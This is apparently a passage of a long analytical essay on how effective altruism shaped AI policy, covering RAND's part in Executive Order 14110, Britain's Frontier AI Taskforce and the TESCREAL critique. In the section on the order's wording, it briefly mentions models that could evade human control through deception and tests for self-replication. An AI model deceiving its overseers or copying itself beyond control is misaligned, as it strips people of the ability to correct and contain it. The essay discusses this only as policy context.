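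Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked alongside Matheny in the White House, was lobbying Congress by the spring. On 19 April 2023 he emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that he had shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties", that it was "not a RAND report", and that recipients should keep it and his name off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted the document kept private because it wasn't final. The email is good evidence that Alstott was quietly trying to persuade Congress, but it doesn't show that he succeeded, and Congress never passed a licensing law.

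The dates also make it hard to argue that the 2023 grants bought RAND's opinions. On 8 March, before either grant, Matheny (2023) urged senators in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* to consider a regulatory framework for AI and a way to track where powerful computing hardware goes and what it is used for. His advice was more specific after the grants. On 22 June, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) asked Congress to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models, and gave a number for each. The money may have paid for that extra detail, but he already held the underlying view. Open Philanthropy had known him since at least 2019, when it funded CSET, and most likely gave RAND money because it agreed with him.

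### What RAND contributed to the order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Bordelon's article on RAND's part in it appeared on 15 December. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised the article in a letter to Matheny, which the committee released in September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz's summary, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were most involved in Section 4, which covers safety and security. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before the signing. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

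The two descriptions can both be true, since officials may use only parts of a think tank's long drafts. Nobody disputes that RAND supplied advice, so the question is how much of it ended up in the order. Cruz claimed that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. The table below compares those recommendations, from Alstott's *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), with the text of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023).

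| Alstott, September 2023 | The order, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them, and identify customers who run very large computations | Owners report clusters. Cloud companies would report large training runs by foreign customers only |
| Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations protect them from theft | Developers report what protection they have. The order sets no minimum |
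| Independent assessors review these models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report the results of their own tests. Nobody gets the power to stop a release |
| A safe harbour lets companies and agencies share safety problems | Section 4 has no equivalent |
| Gene-synthesis companies check who their customers are | The government writes a screening framework, which binds only buyers with federal research funding |
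| Companies screen all synthetic genes above a set length | The same framework applies, with no set length |

Cruz was wrong about all six of Alstott's recommendations. The order covers five of the same subjects, but on each it requires less than Alstott recommended. The White House turned his third recommendation, the closest to licensing, into a reporting requirement.

The strongest evidence of RAND's influence is the order's provisional reporting threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used to train a model. Matheny gave that figure in June, Alstott repeated it in September, and the order adopted it in October. Alstott described it as several times more than any system had used before. Someone who wanted a round number that exempted every existing model might have chosen it independently. But RAND was also submitting drafts, so it is more likely that the White House got the number from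 RAND, or at least that RAND reinforced the choice.

The order's threshold for computing clusters was much higher than Matheny or Alstott had suggested. Matheny had proposed that companies report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, and Alstott more than 10,000. The order set the threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, does roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision then usual for training, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them to qualify, ten times Alstott's figure and a hundred times Matheny's. Neither man's testimony had mentioned the order's lower threshold of 10²³ training operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

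Some of the order's wording reflects worries more typical of AI safety researchers than of national security officials. Its definition of dangerous models includes those that could evade human control through deception, and the order required developers to report any tests for "self-replication or propagation". Alstott's six recommendations mention neither deception nor self-replication. Those ideas may have come through RAND's unpublished drafts, but the frontier labs were already paying for such tests, so officials could have learned of them directly from the companies.

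### The rest of the order

Section 4 was one part of a very long document. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes other parts covering patients, workers, consumers, passengers, students and the government's own use of AI. Of the order's eight guiding principles, only the first is about safety and security. Others promise workers a say through collective bargaining, commit the government to fighting discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare, and call for legal limits on how agencies collect and use personal data. The order also cites the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, co-written by Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of the main critics of effective altruism in Bordelon's reporting.

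The order addressed present harms as well as catastrophic risks, though critics had feared that attention to catastrophe would crowd present harms out. Even Section 4 has a good deal on ordinary cybersecurity and on labelling AI-generated images. The order also told agencies to address the danger that dominant firms would use their chips, data and computing power against competitors, which suggests that its purpose was not to protect Anthropic and OpenAI.

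Cruz read the order very differently, describing Section 4 as a plan to control speech and calling the standards institute's safety guidelines "woke". He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", though Moskovitz and Tuna fund it. Nine months after Matheny had stepped down as an Anthropic trustee, Cruz wrote that he still was one. His letter is a useful record of what Politico had reported but a poor guide to the order.

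### Would the White House have done it anyway?

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) says that the order "built on the voluntary commitments" 15 leading AI companies made in 2023. Given those commitments and the daily news coverage of ChatGPT, the White House would probably have issued some order on AI that year even without RAND. Officials also had an ordinary reason to ask RAND for drafts, since advising the government is its main business.

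White House staffing is a stronger argument for the network's influence. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which used records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, reported that Matheny had hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to help draw up AI policy while Matheny worked at the White House. Buchanan later helped design the limits on chip exports to China. So the officials receiving advice from outsiders whom Open Philanthropy had funded included a former colleague from CSET.

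Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The records support him on money, because Georgetown paid his salary and the federal government reimbursed it every month. The newspaper conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them. Matheny's choice of Buchanan probably affected policy, as senior appointments usually do. But Matheny could make that appointment because the president's staff had hired him, and he had spent years in intelligence research before Open Philanthropy funded CSET.

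The evidence supports the claim that RAND influenced the technical details of the reporting rules, and perhaps of the gene-synthesis rules. The grants may have given it more staff to do that work. Nothing published shows that Open Philanthropy chose the provisions, or that the White House would have left frontier models out of the order without RAND.

### After the order

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In a 2024 paper that Cruz quoted, RAND researchers had warned that a new president could overturn the order and advised Congress to pass something more permanent. Congress did not, and by late 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) was describing the labs' information-sharing with the government as voluntary.

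Agencies had finished the tasks due within 270 days on time, and the federal AI Safety Institute survived the order's revocation under a new name. But the reporting duties, the part RAND had most clearly helped to shape, lasted less than 15 months. The revocation shows that RAND's influence depended on who was president, not that RAND lacked influence in 2023. A network that dominated Washington would have tried to get the rules into law and probably succeeded.

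Later events suggest that officials can want similar rules without help from effective altruists. In May 2026, Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026) reported that the administration was close to adopting many of the policies it had once attacked. Two weeks later, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that David Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had played key roles in lobbying the president not to sign an order. By then, the people with the most effective access to the White House opposed the movement.

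### The House Science Committee's letter

The order also gave a large role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a small federal agency that writes technical standards and was to house the AI Safety Institute. On 14 December 2023, six House Science Committee leaders from both parties wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research. Bordelon covered the letter in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*.

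Explaining the complaint, a spokesperson for the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, said NIST staff told the committee on 2 November that they meant to fund two outside groups, apparently without a competition or a public notice. The spokesperson said NIST then failed to mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. The lawmakers also objected to the quality of AI safety research, which they said often lacked evidence for its claims.

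The letter named neither group. Two people with knowledge of the matter, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, told Bordelon that one of the groups was RAND. The lawmakers had cited a RAND study of AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not been peer-reviewed, which makes the identification more believable. Lucas's spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny it. NIST answered that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

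It remains unclear whether NIST ever paid RAND. The lawmakers still supported the institute. In February 2024, Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat and a signer of the December letter, joined five colleagues in requesting another $10 million for it, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from Rep. Haley Stevens' office. They wanted the government to study AI safety but objected to awarding a grant without competition. That criticism is fair regardless of what RAND's staff believe about extinction, and NIST's reply suggests the letter had some effect.

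### Who staffed Britain's taskforce

Claims about Britain were bolder. Bordelon wrote in October 2023 that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "now largely dominate" the country's efforts to regulate advanced AI. By the end of the year, Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) had gone further, claiming that "the weirdos have captured Westminster."

These claims are easiest to check against the Frontier AI Taskforce, a British science department team chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. A week before Clarke's article, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named its first seven advisers. Three were national security officials, including the head of GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency. The others were a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, the start-up investor Matt Clifford, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and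 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Only Christiano had well-documented roots in effective altruism.

The movement was much better represented among the outside groups that worked with the taskforce. The September report names six, and four of them had received money from Open Philanthropy or similar funders: RAND, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, and ARC Evals, which tested models for catastrophic risks. Some of the taskforce's own researchers had also come from such groups, though others came from DeepMind and Microsoft. By 30 October, Hogarth listed 11 partners in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, including a cybersecurity company and a nonprofit that builds open-source tools for AI governance. So "dominate" is close to right for the early partners, though it is wrong for the advisory board. In 2023 few organisations knew how to test a model for catastrophic abilities, and the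 movement's donors had funded several of them, so a government that wanted such tests had few other partners to choose from.

The most detailed British map was *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), published by The Citizens, a campaigning journalism group. It profiled four people linked to the taskforce and concluded that "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy" had put far-off risks on the agenda. It left out the three security officials and the doctor who made up most of the advisory board. It also conflated Big Tech with effective altruism. Its case against Clifford was that DeepMind's founders had invested in his company, and its case against Bengio was that Google had given money to his institute in Montreal. Both are industry ties unrelated to effective altruism.

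Another profile covered David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), based on the same research, said he had "personally received" about $2.3 million from EA bodies. The Citizens' list of grants adds up to $2.34 million, but such grants normally go to a professor's university and pay for students and computing. The Citizens also called Krueger "core" to the taskforce, but the government had said only that he would help it plan its research before the summit.

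Its complaint about Christiano was much better. He advised the taskforce while one of its partners was the Alignment Research Center, which he had co-founded. He had also worked at OpenAI, whose models the taskforce wanted to test, and the department did not respond when asked whether he still had a financial interest there. The taskforce said that all appointments would follow the department's usual conflict-of-interest policy, but the department would not explain what that meant in practice. An adviser, whatever his philosophy, should have to disclose more when his own organisation works for the body he advises.

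### Why Sunak turned to AI safety

The people known to have advised Prime Minister Rishi Sunak came mostly from the technology industry. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, briefed him in 2023 on whether AI threatened human existence, according to the New Statesman (2026). Time reported that Clifford helped design the taskforce that spring, which was modelled on the team that bought Britain's Covid vaccines.

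Clifford explained the government's reasoning to MPs a week after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said that training GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million, and that he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. He added that nobody could predict what those models would be able to do. A minister could find this worrying without having heard of longtermism, though Clifford was defending his own work.

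The movement probably had an indirect effect through public opinion. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as panicked when Sunak announced the summit in June, after hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, to which Open Philanthropy had given $5.2 million, organised the statement. Without that money, the statement might have been less prominent or might not have existed. But it was influential because leading scientists and the heads of the labs signed it, and the grant doesn't explain why they did.

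### What the taskforce and its successor did

The taskforce recruited researchers, negotiated access to the labs' models and prepared demonstrations for the November summit at Bletchley Park. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) planned the demonstrations around four kinds of risk, including societal harm. The taskforce also hired Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI's social effects. Two months later she told Politico that there was "AI governance hype" as well as AI hype. At the summit, governments discussed bias and election interference along with bioweapons, and Clifford told MPs that he counted bias as a safety risk.

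Better evidence of crowding out comes from elsewhere in government. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reports that, shortly before the summit, the government dismissed eight experts who had advised it on how public bodies use algorithms. The dismissal fits the critics' view that frontier risk was drawing attention away from present harms, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the focus on frontier risk caused it.

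The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Early in 2024, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead the institute's research on societal impacts. The institute survived the change of government that July and is now called the AI Security Institute. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it has tested frontier models since November 2023, mostly for abilities that matter to national security and public safety.

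Britain's taskforce has outlived Biden's order, but it has far less legal force than the order had. Companies let it test their models voluntarily. In 2026, a parliamentarian was still asking ministers whether voluntary commitments were enough, according to correspondence published by the UK Parliament. Whatever influence effective altruists had in Westminster, they did not get the binding rules that many of them wanted.

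Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic in 2025. In the UK government's *Advice Letter* on the appointment, a committee warned that his role could seem to give the company unfair access to government. The appointment deserves scrutiny, but it came too late to show why he acted in 2023.

### The anonymous researchers

Bordelon's last article of the year, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, relied heavily on unnamed sources. One biosecurity researcher called the movement's arrival in Washington "an epic infiltration". Another researcher said constant repetition was making lawmakers treat existential risk as a given. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers spoke to him, and several asked for anonymity because they feared losing EA-linked funding.

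The anonymous sources' fear is evidence that their field depends on the funder's money. If specialists will not criticise a funder under their own names, public debate will probably understate how many people disagree with it. The sources are credible on what their own employers and colleagues told them, but much less so on what changed a senator's mind, which few of them could have seen. Readers can't tell how many worked in the same office, or whether some had lost grants to the people they were criticising. "Infiltration" is an interpretation. The two sources who named RAND as NIST's planned grantee gave Bordelon a more useful claim, because documents could confirm or refute it.

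Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, said on the record that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed researchers to present issues as catastrophic in order to win future grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" the first grant, in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy had not paid it to work on existential risks. In Connell's account, the funder's preferences changed research without the funder having to ask. Comparing what the centre published before and after 2016 could test this.

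The same article includes evidence against its claim that the movement was "dominating" the debate. Representative Ted Lieu was noncommittal when a campaigner from the Future of Life Institute urged him to restrict open-source models. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, had heard that the newcomers were "having trouble getting through" because they asked for huge changes instead of modest, concrete ones. One of the anonymous researchers agreed, saying that frightening stories hold a policymaker's interest for only a meeting or two unless someone suggests something to do. RAND offered the White House a reporting rule with a specific number in it, which may help explain why it got further than most.

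## The TESCREAL critique and the groups it joins together

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, traced ideas rather than the grants and jobs that Politico's reporters traced. In "The TESCREAL bundle", which the journal First Monday published in April 2024, they argue that seven overlapping ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that all seven go back to eugenics. AGI has no agreed definition, but the term usually means a system that could match people at nearly any intellectual task. Gebru and Torres are largely right about who founded and funded the first AGI companies, but their label is a poor guide to AI policy because it covers both people who want AI stopped and people who want it sooner.

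The acronym began as shorthand for a list of movements. In a July 2023 conversation published as Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said their draft had become unmanageable because every time they introduced someone like Nick Bostrom, they had to list all the movements he was connected to.

### The seven ideologies

Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online guide to the paper, presents the seven ideologies in roughly the order they appeared.

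- Transhumanists think people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds, perhaps until they become something other than human.
- Extropians, the first organised transhumanists, expected technology and free markets to expand intelligence and lifespan without limit.
- Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to overtake humanity and transform the world abruptly.
- Modern cosmists want our descendants, some of them digital, to spread through space and re-engineer the universe.

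The other three are effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism. Many of their followers have concluded that AI is the most important thing to reason about.

The four futurist ideologies are closely related. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critique for a magazine with links to effective altruism, Brennan calls cosmism a near-synonym of extropianism. Rationalism and effective altruism are different, since people can improve their reasoning or give to charity without wanting a posthuman future.

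### How the argument runs

Gebru and Torres start with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock by controlling who has children. California sterilised people in the name of eugenics from 1909 until 1979. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. The second wave came when genetic engineering made it conceivable to change people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

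The paper then traces the people and money that connect the movements. The same names recur in several of them, and a few rich donors funded many of the organisations. Members also share a belief that AGI will bring either paradise or extinction. People who held this belief founded companies to build AGI, and their fear of extinction gave them a reason to build it before anyone less careful did.

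*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, sorts the evidence into three kinds: writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and their finances, and historical scholarship on eugenics and transhumanism. Jaiswal also notes that Gebru and Torres qualify their claim, saying the ideologies drive the AGI race "even though not everyone associated with the goal" believes in them.

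The paper ends by arguing that nobody can establish that a system meant to do everything is safe. Engineers test a product against the job it is supposed to do, and such a system has no defined job. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with narrow, stated purposes. Their argument deserves an answer regardless of what Galton believed. Government testers at Britain's AI Security Institute check general models for particular dangerous abilities, but they can check only for the dangers they have thought of.

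### Founders and donors

The paper is strongest on the history of who founded and funded what. The technology investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to work on superhuman AI. DeepMind's founders won Thiel's backing after the institute's 2010 summit, and Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind too. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for a 2007 book co-edited by Ben Goertzel, the leading modern cosmist. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies.

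These public facts support the claim that DeepMind and Anthropic might have started later, or with different owners, without these circles.

Some retellings are less reliable. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy to the Center for AI Safety under "xAI", Musk's AI company, because the center's director advised xAI. Nothing suggests that xAI received the money. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that Musk signed the open letter calling for a pause and announced xAI the next day. He announced it in July 2023, more than three months later. But he had registered the company that March, around the time of the letter, so it is fair to complain, as she did, that he called for a pause while preparing to compete.

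The claim about present power needs different evidence, because most of the money no longer comes from the early investors. Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023 was 20 times what Bankman-Fried put into Anthropic. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, which gave OpenAI an ordinary commercial reason to build a better product.

The paper also credits eight current and former billionaires, including Dustin Moskovitz and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, with contributing tens of billions of dollars to the bundle. Moskovitz has paid for research by people who want frontier AI regulated, while Andreessen opposes regulating it, so readers can learn very little from the two men's combined total about which policies the money supports.

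### What the eugenic ancestry shows

Torres told the Truthdig audience that transhumanism is "uncontroversially" a version of eugenics called liberal eugenics, in which individuals choose enhancements without state compulsion. Some philosophers who defend enhancement use that name. But whether the label discredits transhumanism depends on how broadly one defines eugenics. If it means any attempt to improve inherited traits, it includes transhumanism, but it also includes parents who screen embryos for a fatal disease, so the label is no longer damning. Defining it as the sterilisation of people whom officials consider unfit would make the label damning, but modern transhumanists don't advocate that.

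A movement's intellectual ancestry is also weak evidence of what its members believe now. Researchers who study bias in algorithms use correlation and regression, statistical methods that Galton developed, but this does not make the researchers eugenicists. Effective altruism has the weakest historical link to eugenics of the TESCREAL groups. By Globaia's own account, it began with fighting global poverty and only later turned to the far future.

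Gebru and Torres have a reply, which is that the old attitudes survive. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, describes racism, classism, ableism and sexism as still widespread in the movement to build AGI. The paper cites messages from a 1996 Extropian mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence, and approving references to Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and IQ. It also cites a 2002 paper in which Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children, among the existential risks. (Bostrom noted in the same passage that measured IQs had been rising, and he expected genetic engineering to make the question moot.)

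The evidence most damaging to effective altruism itself is a system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for scoring people by their expected long-term value. According to Carla Cremer, a former member of the movement, it deducted points from anyone with a normal IQ of 100. People working on AI could score highest, and those working on poverty or climate scored low. This is good evidence that some staff at a central EA organisation judged people by IQ, but not that they held the racial views on the Extropian list.

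None of this shows how common such attitudes are. Torres described their first article on the subject as cataloguing "some of the more egregious and shocking instances", and a catalogue of the worst statements can't show what the typical member thinks. A survey or a random sample of forum posts could, but the paper has neither, so the claim that such attitudes are "widespread" remains unproven.

Scholars disagree about the genealogy. *Whose Safety?* (2026) accepts it and applies it to AI safety, arguing that the humanity AI safety's followers hope to save leaves out Black and other marginalised people. The original argument was mainly about why people build AGI, so this stretches it to cover a field in which many people want to restrain the builders. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) is more cautious and describes the seven groups as "distinct but overlapping communities".

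Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, has called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and said that it ignores other strands in the history of AI. The dates support his historical point. The 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched the field aimed at machines capable of the most advanced human thought, two years before Huxley's essay on transhumanism. Torres replied in 2026 that being polemical is in the eye of the beholder, which doesn't address the historical point.

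*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same method against the critics, tracing their rhetoric to religious and political debates of the early and mid-twentieth century. These include debates about Christian postmillennialism, the belief that a golden age will precede Christ's return. Even if the essay is correct about these origins, Gebru and Torres could still be right about AI companies, and the people they criticise should likewise not be judged wrong because of where their ideas came from.

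### How many people hold all seven views?

Brennan gives Gebru and Torres more credit than most critics do. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely and Andreessen wants it accelerated, but Brennan thinks they share several unusual assumptions: human minds aren't special, the future will soon become very strange, AI will largely determine its course, and our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. So an outsider trying to follow arguments in Silicon Valley may well find the TESCREAL label useful.

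Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the views as holding the rest. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle space. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the point by joking that he had never met a cosmist but had now learned that he and the cosmists were great friends.

Globaia's lists of leading figures allow a rough check. They name 18 people under the seven headings, and 13 of them appear under only one. Bostrom appears under four, the most of anyone. He is the only individual on the lists who connects effective altruism or longtermism to the other five ideologies, although Yudkowsky's institute, which Globaia lists under singularitarianism, rationalism and longtermism, also does. The lists only give examples, and they miss some overlap. Globaia lists Goertzel only as a cosmist, for instance, but elsewhere describes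 him as a transhumanist and a participant in Extropian circles. Still, if the bundle is "largely the same people wearing different hats", as the guide presents it, more of the people listed should appear under several headings.

Torres's account of Bostrom has a similar gap. Torres describes him as a transhumanist, a former Extropian and a founder of longtermism who expects the singularity. For rationalism and effective altruism, Torres cites only Bostrom's close links to those groups. For cosmism, Torres cites only that he is a close colleague of Goertzel, a cosmist, which does not show that Bostrom is one himself.

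Gebru and Torres can fairly answer that they never required anyone to hold all seven views. They use "TESCREAList" for people who hold any of them, and ideas can share a history without any one person believing them all. This defends their historical thesis, but it makes the label less informative, because readers can't tell from it which of the seven views a person holds or what that person thinks about anything else.

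James Hughes and Eli Sennesh went further in June 2023, in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", calling the concept a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with mutually exclusive tenets. Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a left-leaning futurist group, is a counterexample, since the Extropians wanted markets to steer the future and he does not. The two were still disputing the acronym on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). They are right that the philosophies conflict politically. But "conspiracy theory" is unfair to the TESCREAL paper, which relies mostly on published writings and known investments, and whose main argument doesn't require a secret plan.

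Torres tends to make the bundle sound more unified than the evidence allows. Torres's later reference-book entry, *TESCREAL*, calls it a movement that dates from the early 1990s and has become enormously influential in Silicon Valley. A movement has members who can act together, whereas people can share an ideology without knowing one another. The conduct of Goertzel, the bundle's best-known cosmist, fits a shared ideology better than a movement, since he spent September 2026 accusing effective altruists of manipulating the media.

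### Is the shared vision dangerous?

Torres left longtermism partly because of reading about utopian movements that became violent. Many of those movements combined a vision of a perfect future with the belief that good ends justify the means. Longtermists can reason in a similar way. By one of Bostrom's estimates, 10⁵⁸ people, most of them digital, could live in the accessible universe. Reducing the risk of extinction by even one in a trillion would then add 10⁴⁶ expected lives, which outweighs the needs of everyone alive today.

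Brennan replies that hardly anyone acts on this arithmetic. People who work on AI risk generally think the danger is large and near, and philosophers sympathetic to longtermism treat sums with tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve. Torres's examples of alarming conduct include fundraising, advising governments and coaching people to talk to journalists, which environmental groups also do. Bankman-Fried is a harder case for Brennan, who says that effective altruists universally condemned his fraud. But condemning the fraud after it came out doesn't show that his beliefs played no part in it. Still, one fraud is weak evidence for a prediction about a whole family of ideologies.

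### People who want AI stopped and people who want it faster

Accelerationists are the best test of the TESCREAL grouping. They want AI developed as quickly as possible with few restrictions, and they use "doomer" as an insult. When accelerationism came up at the Truthdig event, Gebru wondered whether they might have to include it, and Torres joked that the acronym might need to get "even clunkier". Neither treated the dispute between accelerationists and "doomers" as a problem for the theory.

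Torres argues that AI's boosters and doomers want the same future, with digital minds, immortality and the colonisation of space. They disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone on the way there. Torres describes their visions as "more or less identical", and Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* presents their quarrel as a split within one tradition. Some accelerationists do fit this description, because they hope to spread consciousness through the universe.

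Andreessen fits less well. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) links him to longtermist ethics by quoting his claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". But the deaths he mentions come from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, so someone who thought only the next 20 years mattered could make the same argument.

Even people who share a vision of the future and reason the same way can lobby Congress for opposite laws if they disagree about the risk of extinction. Suppose two people both value the good future at 100 points and extinction at zero. A ten-year pause would halve the risk of extinction but delay the good future, reducing its value to 99. One person puts the risk without a pause at 1%. For this person, building now is worth 99 points and pausing about 98.5, so a pause is a mistake. The other puts the risk at 50%. For them, building now is worth 50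 points and pausing about 74, so a pause is urgent.

Torres is outside the bundle but, according to Brennan, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On that question, Torres is closer to Yudkowsky, whom the paper criticises, than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen. A map that sorted people by what they want governments to do would group them quite differently.

The grouping fits the labs best. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic warned about dangerous AI and then built more powerful AI. Their fear of AGI and their desire for it led to the same action, much as Gebru and Torres describe. But that isn't true of researchers and campaigners who have never built a frontier model and want governments to ban such models.

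The shared vision may also predict what people pay attention to. Someone who thinks AGI will bring paradise or extinction is likely to consider biased hiring software minor. When asked about present harms, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Gebru complains that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called her concerns minuscule beside his. This worry about priorities is reasonable, and researchers could test it by counting what each group funds, publishes and lobbies for.

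### A donor, a researcher and an investor

Three examples are an effective altruist who gives a tenth of her salary to buy malaria nets, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Andreessen. Bengio, who advised Britain's taskforce, did not come to AI through effective altruism, and Gebru, who knows him, said he "was not in that bundle".

| | What the TESCREAL label implies | AI policy |
|---|---|---|
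| Malaria donor | She counts, as an effective altruist, so she should want AGI and a posthuman future | Unknown. She may favour strict rules, or have no view |
| Bengio | He was outside the bundle, so nothing follows | Binding rules for frontier labs |
| Andreessen | He counts, so he should want AGI | Faster development and few rules |

The TESCREAL label gets only Andreessen right, and we could make the same prediction from knowing that his firm invests in AI companies, without Galton or cosmism. The label attributes to the donor beliefs she may never have considered. Large EA funders do support AI work as well as malaria nets, so her movement has a collective interest in AI policy, but their grants aren't evidence of her opinions.

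Bengio is the most awkward case for the theory because he came to fear extinction without having belonged to any of the seven groups. Gebru says he talked to Tegmark and "all of a sudden" became a doomer, which she takes as a sign of a secular religion. The conversation may have mattered, but scientists also change their minds when the technology changes, and Bengio's shift came as chatbots improved much faster than he had expected. Treating every outsider's agreement as conversion rules out the possibility that evidence persuaded any of them.

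### Broader and narrower labels in 2026

By September 2026 Torres was focusing on effective altruism alone. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres 2026) calls the movement "a dangerous cult". It also calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" because Dario Amodei was among the earliest effective altruists. Amodei did have that early tie, but it doesn't make Anthropic, a commercial company, an EA organization.

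Much of the essay is about hypocrisy. Torres says the movement's main umbrella charity secretly spent $18.5 million on an Oxfordshire mansion, and that wealthy backers gave William MacAskill a $10 million budget to promote a book while he spoke publicly about living modestly. Donors may well care about this, but it has no bearing on whether a licensing law is wise or whether effective altruists wrote it. Torres's forecast that Anthropic's stock market listing will send billions to the movement matters more for policy, but it depends on what the shareholders do with their money.

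A day earlier, the essayist Venkatesh Rao had proposed a much broader label in *EA Safety* (2026), the "EA formation", which he describes as extending through philanthropy, rationalism, longtermism, AI safety, AI governance and parts of the AI industry. Rao has friends in these circles and doesn't think their aims are generally malign. He argues that, because the formation has no formal membership, people should be counted as part of it if a recognisable set of ideas and methods has shaped how they act.

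Rao criticizes those methods. People in the formation readily say they are 60% confident instead of 80%, but he thinks they rarely doubt the model that produced the number. The model may leave out things that another culture, discipline or moral tradition would notice. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and recommends spending accordingly. Rao would ask who decided what counts as a catastrophe, and why that forecaster should set the priorities.

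Rao's label is more accurate than TESCREAL about the accelerationists because it places Andreessen outside the formation, where he belongs if the subject is the people who promote AI safety. It also allows for influence without membership, which is how ideas usually spread. For example, a civil servant might learn to think in expected values from a colleague without ever hearing of MacAskill.

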